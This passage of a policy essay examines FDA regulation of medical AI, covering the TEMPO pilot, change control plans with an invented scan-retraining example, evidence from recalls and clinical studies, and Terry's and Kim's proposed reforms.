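In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot with a similar bargain, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). It works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare model that links payment for managing chronic disease to patients' results. According to Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), participating manufacturers can ask the FDA to use enforcement discretion. Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* explains that devices without premarket authorisation could then reach patients earlier, while the FDA reviews data from their use.

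ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA expects to admit no more than about ten US manufacturers to the pilot in each clinical area and will screen out devices with a potential for serious risk. When the article was published, the FDA had not specified how much evidence a company would need to enter.

TEMPO goes further than the Pre-Cert pilot did, because patients can use a device that has not completed the ordinary review. It also avoids some of Pre-Cert's legal problems, since enforcement discretion doesn't require a new route to market. The link with Medicare may help with the gap the FDA noticed in 2020, because tying payment to results gives somebody a reason to measure them.

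### From the 2019 proposal to change control plans

While testing Pre-Cert, the FDA also had to decide how to regulate adaptive algorithms, which keep learning while in use. Its April 2019 discussion paper proposed that a developer describe in advance what it expected to change and how it would control the risks. The FDA would review both descriptions along with the original product. Changes that stayed within them could then go ahead without another full review.

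Terry described this proposal as "somewhat based on" Pre-Cert, citing its "total product lifecycle" approach and its requirement for robust monitoring of changes. A year later he took the proposal as a sign that the FDA remained committed to Pre-Cert and might apply a similar structure to other difficult software.

Terry was right that the 2019 proposal resembled Pre-Cert, but under Pre-Cert a company could have earned the freedom to make major changes through its general record. The 2019 proposal limited that freedom to one product and to a set of changes that the FDA had already considered.

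Only the second idea became law. In December 2022, three months after the FDA closed Pre-Cert, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which list changes that a maker may carry out later without a new submission. The law covers devices with 510(k) clearance or premarket approval, and it isn't limited to AI.

The FDA issued final guidance on PCCPs for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. It recommends that a plan contain:

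- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for carrying them out, covering data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination

The changes should keep the device within its intended use. A plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, so adaptive algorithms are not excluded in principle. But the method is better suited to periodic retraining, because performance tests require a fixed version and an algorithm that changes with every patient never stays fixed for long.

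The law also limits how far changes can accumulate from one product to the next. A competitor that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one the maker later updated under the plan.

### An invented example: retraining a brain-scan program

Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that detects bleeding on brain scans. The figures here are invented. In a test on 1,000 scans, the cleared version detects bleeding on 180 of the 200 scans that show it (90%) and reports no bleeding on 704 of the 800 normal scans (88%).

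The PCCP lets the company retrain the program on scans from more hospitals. Before releasing a new version, the company must show that the program finds at least 90% of bleeds overall and at least 87% on each make of scanner, and that it correctly identifies at least 85% of normal scans as normal.

The retrained version finds 188 bleeds (94%) and correctly clears 696 normal scans (87%), so it meets both overall requirements. But 40 of the bleeds come from one make of scanner, and it finds only 34 of those (85%). The company therefore cannot release it under the plan, even though it is better on average.

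A later version finds 186 bleeds overall (93%), passes 692 normal scans (86.5%) and finds 36 of the 40 bleeds from the difficult scanner (90%). The company can release this version without a new submission, provided it follows the rest of the plan. Detecting tumours as well would be a new intended use, which the plan doesn't cover and the FDA would need to review.

The example also shows how much the details of a plan matter. With so few cases, luck can decide the result: the failed version would have passed if it had found one more bleed on the difficult scanner, since 35 out of 40 is 87.5%. A company that keeps retraining and testing on the same 1,000 scans may eventually produce a version that passes by chance, so a careful reviewer would ask for fresh test data or a limit on repeated attempts.

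A PCCP therefore moves some of the FDA's work earlier. The agency sets the test in advance, but the company runs it and judges the result. The FDA still relies on the developer's internal processes, though much more narrowly than under Pre-Cert, and it can check the company's records against a specific promise.

### Generative AI and the 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to fit into this arrangement. A company can count the errors of a program that looks for bleeds on scans, because a bleed is either there or not. Errors are harder to count for a chatbot that discusses symptoms, since it can give thousands of acceptable answers and as many subtly bad ones. Many such systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers even when nobody has changed the model. They therefore don't meet the usual definition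 of a locked algorithm, even though they don't learn in use. A device maker that rents its model from another company also may not control when the model changes.

Sources conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. The clearance of a product called UpDoc is relevant but doesn't settle the question alone, because a product could use a language model for conversation while fixed rules produce the medical recommendation. People could reasonably disagree about whether to call that a generative AI device.

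In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked, among other things, whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards. There is a good argument for doing so, because no test before launch can cover everything patients and doctors will type into an open text box, and some failures will appear only in use.

The shortage of health-benefit measures in the Pre-Cert pilot is a reason for caution. Harm from a chatbot may be especially hard to detect. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, the company may record a satisfied user and never learn about the heart attack. To make up for weaker evidence at the start, monitoring would have to track what happened to at least a sample of patients. It would also need a deadline for adequate evidence. The regular re-evaluation that Cortez, Terry and Cohen suggested in 2017 would provide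 one, if the FDA were prepared to withdraw products that failed it.

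## Too thin or too strict: the evidence, the opposing case and Terry's remedies

Whether FDA review is too light is partly a factual question. When Terry was writing, researchers had published little about how AI devices performed after sale, so he used figures for medical devices in general.

### The Associated Press analysis

In 2019 Terry cited a November 2018 Associated Press analysis, which reported that the FDA had set out to be "first in the world" to approve new devices, that annual approvals had tripled, and that the agency was relying on less rigorous studies. Safety warning letters, which the FDA sends to companies it believes have broken the rules, had fallen by 80%.

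These figures fit Terry's account of loosening review, but they are weak evidence about software because he reports them without separating software from other devices, such as catheters and hip implants. More approvals could result from easier review or from more applications. Fewer letters could result from weaker enforcement, better behaviour by companies or a switch to other enforcement methods.

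The tripling also cannot describe all devices that reached the market in the past decade, because Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts about 950 device authorisations a quarter from 2016 to 2025, with little change over time. It must refer to a narrower group of devices or an earlier period. Authorisations of AI devices did rise, from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024.

### How AI devices reach the market

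Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which is based on comparison with an older product. Kim finds that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list (96%) took this route, and that only 16 were in class III. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports almost the same share among 691 devices from 1995 to 2023, of which 668 had 510(k) clearance, 20 went through De Novo and three had premarket approval.

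Terry's worry about "regulation by predicate" therefore applies to most of the field. Kim traces the predicates of WRDensity, a program cleared in 2020 that uses AI to assess breast density, back to 1991, where the FDA's records stop. Some of those products contain no AI. The risk classes are also coarse. Class II includes both a program that analyses snoring and one that assesses a stroke in its first six hours. The five largest categories contain nearly half of all AI devices, and the FDA has written no AI-specific requirements for any of them.

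### What testing the devices had

Kim goes too far in saying that the 510(k) route has no requirements for testing, "clinical or otherwise". The statute Kim quotes lets the FDA ask for data when a device's technology differs from its predicate's, and many companies supply clinical data. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 and none for 218, and the information was missing for the other 180.

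The studies tend to be modest. Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 368 had some details of a study and only six had a randomised trial. Most of the studies that described their data collection used existing records. Where a company gave the sample size, the median was 300.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would feel directly, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34.

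The title overstates what the method can support. The team found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that weren't linked there. Abulibdeh and colleagues also accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean the FDA's oversight was deficient. And some products don't need a survival trial, such as a program that measures the size of a heart chamber, which mostly needs to be accurate.

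Accuracy on new patients is a more reasonable minimum, and the evidence on it is concerning. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology, 70 of which did worse on data from outside their development sets. The drop was 5% or less for about half, but more than 20% for a few. The review covered radiology algorithms in general, so it doesn't measure how often FDA-cleared products fail, but it does show why a company's results on its own data are not enough.

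### Recalls and adverse events

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

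Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Study information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Hardware has a much larger association with recall than missing clinical studies do, although the first three rows make it look as if studies prevent recalls. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, devices that included hardware had about 4.5 times the recall rate of standalone software. Devices missing study information had 1.4 times the recall rate of devices with it, and the 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no effect. Ren and colleagues still treat missing study information as a risk factor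 because they accepted an 80% probability as evidence.

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. Some of the association they found may therefore come from scanners and other machines, which companies can recall for faults unrelated to the algorithm.

The 2.1% recall rate for standalone software could mean that most of it is fairly safe, or that its errors are hard to notice. Adverse-event reports don't show which explanation is right. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report for 826 of the 903 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 that companies had recalled, so a lack of reports is poor evidence of safety. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was how people used the product.

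Most of this evidence is about hospital products, since radiology accounts for 78% of the devices in Abulibdeh and colleagues' count. It gives some support to Terry's milder complaint, that the FDA evaluates medical AI using unsuitable comparisons. It can't test his stronger charge that protection for consumers is "exceptionally thin", because many health apps never go to the FDA.

### Products that stay in professionals' hands

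Where Terry finds the FDA too strict, he mostly objects to its control over who can buy a product. The agency decides whether a device needs a prescription, and it allows few diagnostic tests to be sold over the counter (pregnancy tests are an exception). Terry calls the result a "professional distribution stack", in which doctors and other licensed professionals stand between the product and its buyer. He thinks professional bodies use outdated rules to protect their members' income after the technology has become safer.

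His examples involve different kinds of barrier. Hearing aids come closest to a case against the FDA. In *Hearing Aids And The Sound Of Mobile Health Disruption* (2016), Terry suggested the hearing-aid market might offer a regulatory model for health apps and wearables. He blamed high prices and a lack of innovation on FDA rules that confined sales to physicians and audiologists. Congress ordered an over-the-counter category in 2017, and the FDA's rule creating it took effect in October 2022.

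The problem with contact lenses was that prescribers often sold them too. The FTC made prescribers give patients a copy of their prescription so that patients could shop elsewhere, though they still needed a prescription to buy lenses.

The case of Sedasys, the automated sedation machine, is harder to interpret. The FDA delayed approving it, then limited its use to colonoscopies and a similar examination of the upper gut. The American Society of Anesthesiologists campaigned against the machine, then published guidelines on its use without endorsing it. The society's members had a financial interest, because Sedasys cost far less than an anaesthesiologist. Terry plausibly blames professional opposition for the machine's failure, but a product limited to two procedures might have struggled anyway.

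The FDA can remove a prescription requirement, but it can't make hospitals buy a machine that their specialists dislike. Competition law may be more useful against professional lobbying. Terry notes that Texas relaxed its restrictions on telemedicine while the FTC was investigating them.

### The red flag

In nineteenth-century England, the Locomotive Acts required a man with a red flag to walk in front of large road vehicles. Terry worried that a few conspicuous failures of diagnostic AI could provoke a similarly defensive overreaction from regulators. He thought it would be unhelpful to make a doctor "carry a red flag" in front of every diagnostic AI.

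Terry was open to human involvement. He could imagine a more moderate system in which clinicians mediate the AI's diagnoses, and he compared the choice to the rules for nurse practitioners, who work independently in some states and under a doctor's supervision in others. When he returned to the comparison in 2019, he said he was not endorsing it as a model for AI.

The exclusion for clinical decision support (CDS) software is a little like the red flag requirement, because a product can escape FDA review only if a doctor is there to check its reasoning. But a company that wants to do without the doctor can submit its product for review instead. Requiring a doctor's check for every product would be more expensive and might not add much safety. Kim cites studies in which AI advice reinforced doctors' correct decisions somewhat and their mistakes much more.

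Terry's two complaints are compatible, because the FDA could demand better evidence about a product and then let anyone buy it. But they are in tension in practice, because a test used at home has no clinician to catch its errors and so needs stronger evidence than the same test in a clinic.

### The case for less review

Review costs companies money and makes patients wait for useful products, and the recall studies measure neither effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, emphasises both. Delay could do a lot of harm in diagnosis, where doctors already make many mistakes. Terry himself cites an Institute of Medicine estimate that 5% of US adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error. A program that reduced such errors would help more people if it arrived a year earlier.

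The FDA accepts part of this argument. According to Kim, the agency now counts a patient's inability to get a potentially life-saving treatment as a safety concern. But nobody knows which programs reduce errors until someone tests them, and a company that wants to skip the test has money at stake. The FDA refused a 2026 petition for lighter review.

The low recall rate for standalone software is probably the best evidence for lighter review. It is less persuasive because there is no reliable way to detect a missed diagnosis.

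### The case for a different kind of review

Kim thinks the FDA was wrong to treat AI as a device in the first place. Kim is a postdoctoral fellow in law and computer science at Ohio State University, and the article acknowledges a National Science Foundation grant.

Kim argues that regulators can learn much less about what a product will do from a neural network's design than from a catheter's. An engineer can work out many of a catheter's safe uses from its diameter, pressure and flow rate, but two neural networks with the same structure and training data can learn different things. So a company that shows its AI has the "same technological characteristics" as a predicate has shown very little about how the AI will perform. Kim compares AI to drugs, whose effects researchers discover mainly by trying them. In 1986 the consumer law scholar Vincent Brannigan told Congress that FDA staff treated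 software as "some kind of new bedpan", and Kim believes the agency has repeated the mistake with AI.

Kim considers three reforms:

- Keep AI within device law, but let a product use a predicate only if it performs at least as well on recent data it was not trained on. The FDA could also refuse clearance because of likely uses beyond the stated one.
- Move AI to the FDA's drug centre, which is used to judging products by trials. Its staff would need new expertise, and each new version of a model might need its own application.
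- Create a separate FDA centre for medical AI. Kim prefers this in the long run, while conceding that the FDA's staff cuts in 2025 make it a low priority.

The case for testing performance is stronger than the claim that AI can't be a device. The legal definition depends largely on what a product is for, and Congress implicitly accepted that software could meet that definition when it excluded only certain software functions in 2016. Kim's boundary for black-box AI is also doubtful. It would separate linear models, which add up separate effects, from nonlinear ones, in which the effects are entangled. But a doctor can follow a small decision tree, which is nonlinear, more easily than a linear model with 10,000 inputs.

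The first reform doesn't depend on any of this. It would address much of Terry's complaint about predicates. Kim does not think it would need a full clinical trial, but Congress would have to amend the statute.

### Replacing the legal tests

Terry's proposals extend beyond the FDA. The most ambitious is to abandon, or at least supplement, "device" and "practice of medicine" as the tests for regulating health care AI. Terry wants regulators to judge an AI system by its own risks and benefits, regardless of what it replaces. For example, a robot that replaces a harmless hospital food cart may still pose risks.

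This would help with software that behaves partly like a product and partly like a practitioner, but both terms are written into law. The FDA's authority over this software depends on the word "device", so the agency can't replace it through guidance, and each state has its own medical practice act. Any new test would also need a boundary, which companies would dispute as they dispute the present one. Supplementing the old terms is more realistic than abandoning them, and a performance requirement like Kim's would be one way to do it.

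### Asking whether a product is worth its price

Terry would also have regulators consider comparative benefit and cost. Suppose a program finds one more cancer in every 1,000 scans than the program a hospital already uses, and costs $50 more per scan. The FDA's legal standard for devices doesn't include price, but Terry would ask whether finding that extra cancer is worth $50,000.

Terry points to Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assess the comparative effectiveness or cost-effectiveness of new drugs. Their findings affect what each country's health system pays for. The closest US body is the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, but the Affordable Care Act restricts its use of the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines how long people live with how well. Some disability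 advocates oppose the measure because it can give less value to extending a disabled person's life.

Insurers and Medicare may therefore be better placed than the FDA to apply this remedy. Abulibdeh and colleagues complain that payers cover cleared devices whether or not there is evidence that they improve outcomes. Payers could ask for that evidence without any change to the definition of a device.

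### Including data protection

Terry considers a product that works well but mishandles people's data to be a poor-quality product. He describes a Boston hospital that sent some children home with a video robot after surgery so that staff could check on them. HIPAA's privacy rules would presumably cover the hospital's robot, but not one that a family bought from a shop. Terry thought Apple's app store rules might protect iPhone users' health data better than any existing regulation.

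If the FDA reviewed data protection, it could ask a maker what its product collects and who receives the information. But the agency has no general mandate over privacy. Congress gave it explicit cybersecurity powers over connected devices in December 2022, but security rules mainly keep intruders out and don't stop a company from selling data it collected. FDA review would also miss every app that isn't a device. A general privacy law would reach more of the products Terry worries about.

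### One regime for consumers and professionals

Terry opposed separate consumer and professional regimes because companies can easily reword their claims. His 2018 article gives the example of an app called Ultimeyes, whose maker claimed that it improved vision by 31% on average until the FTC charged the company with deception. The app store listing then said only that many users saw their "vision score" in the app improve.

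Under a single regime, two programs that do the same job would face the same basic standards, whoever buys them. Current law often treats them differently. The CDS exclusion covers only software that supports professionals, and the FDA's wellness policy depends on what the maker says the product is for. Congress would have to rewrite the exclusion, but the FDA could change its wellness policy itself.

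Keeping some distinction is defensible, because a cardiologist may recognise a bad heart trace that a patient would believe. A single regime could allow for this by requiring each maker to test its product with the people who will use it. Home users would need clearer instructions and perhaps a lower rate of false alarms, but a maker couldn't avoid the test by calling its product a wellness aid.
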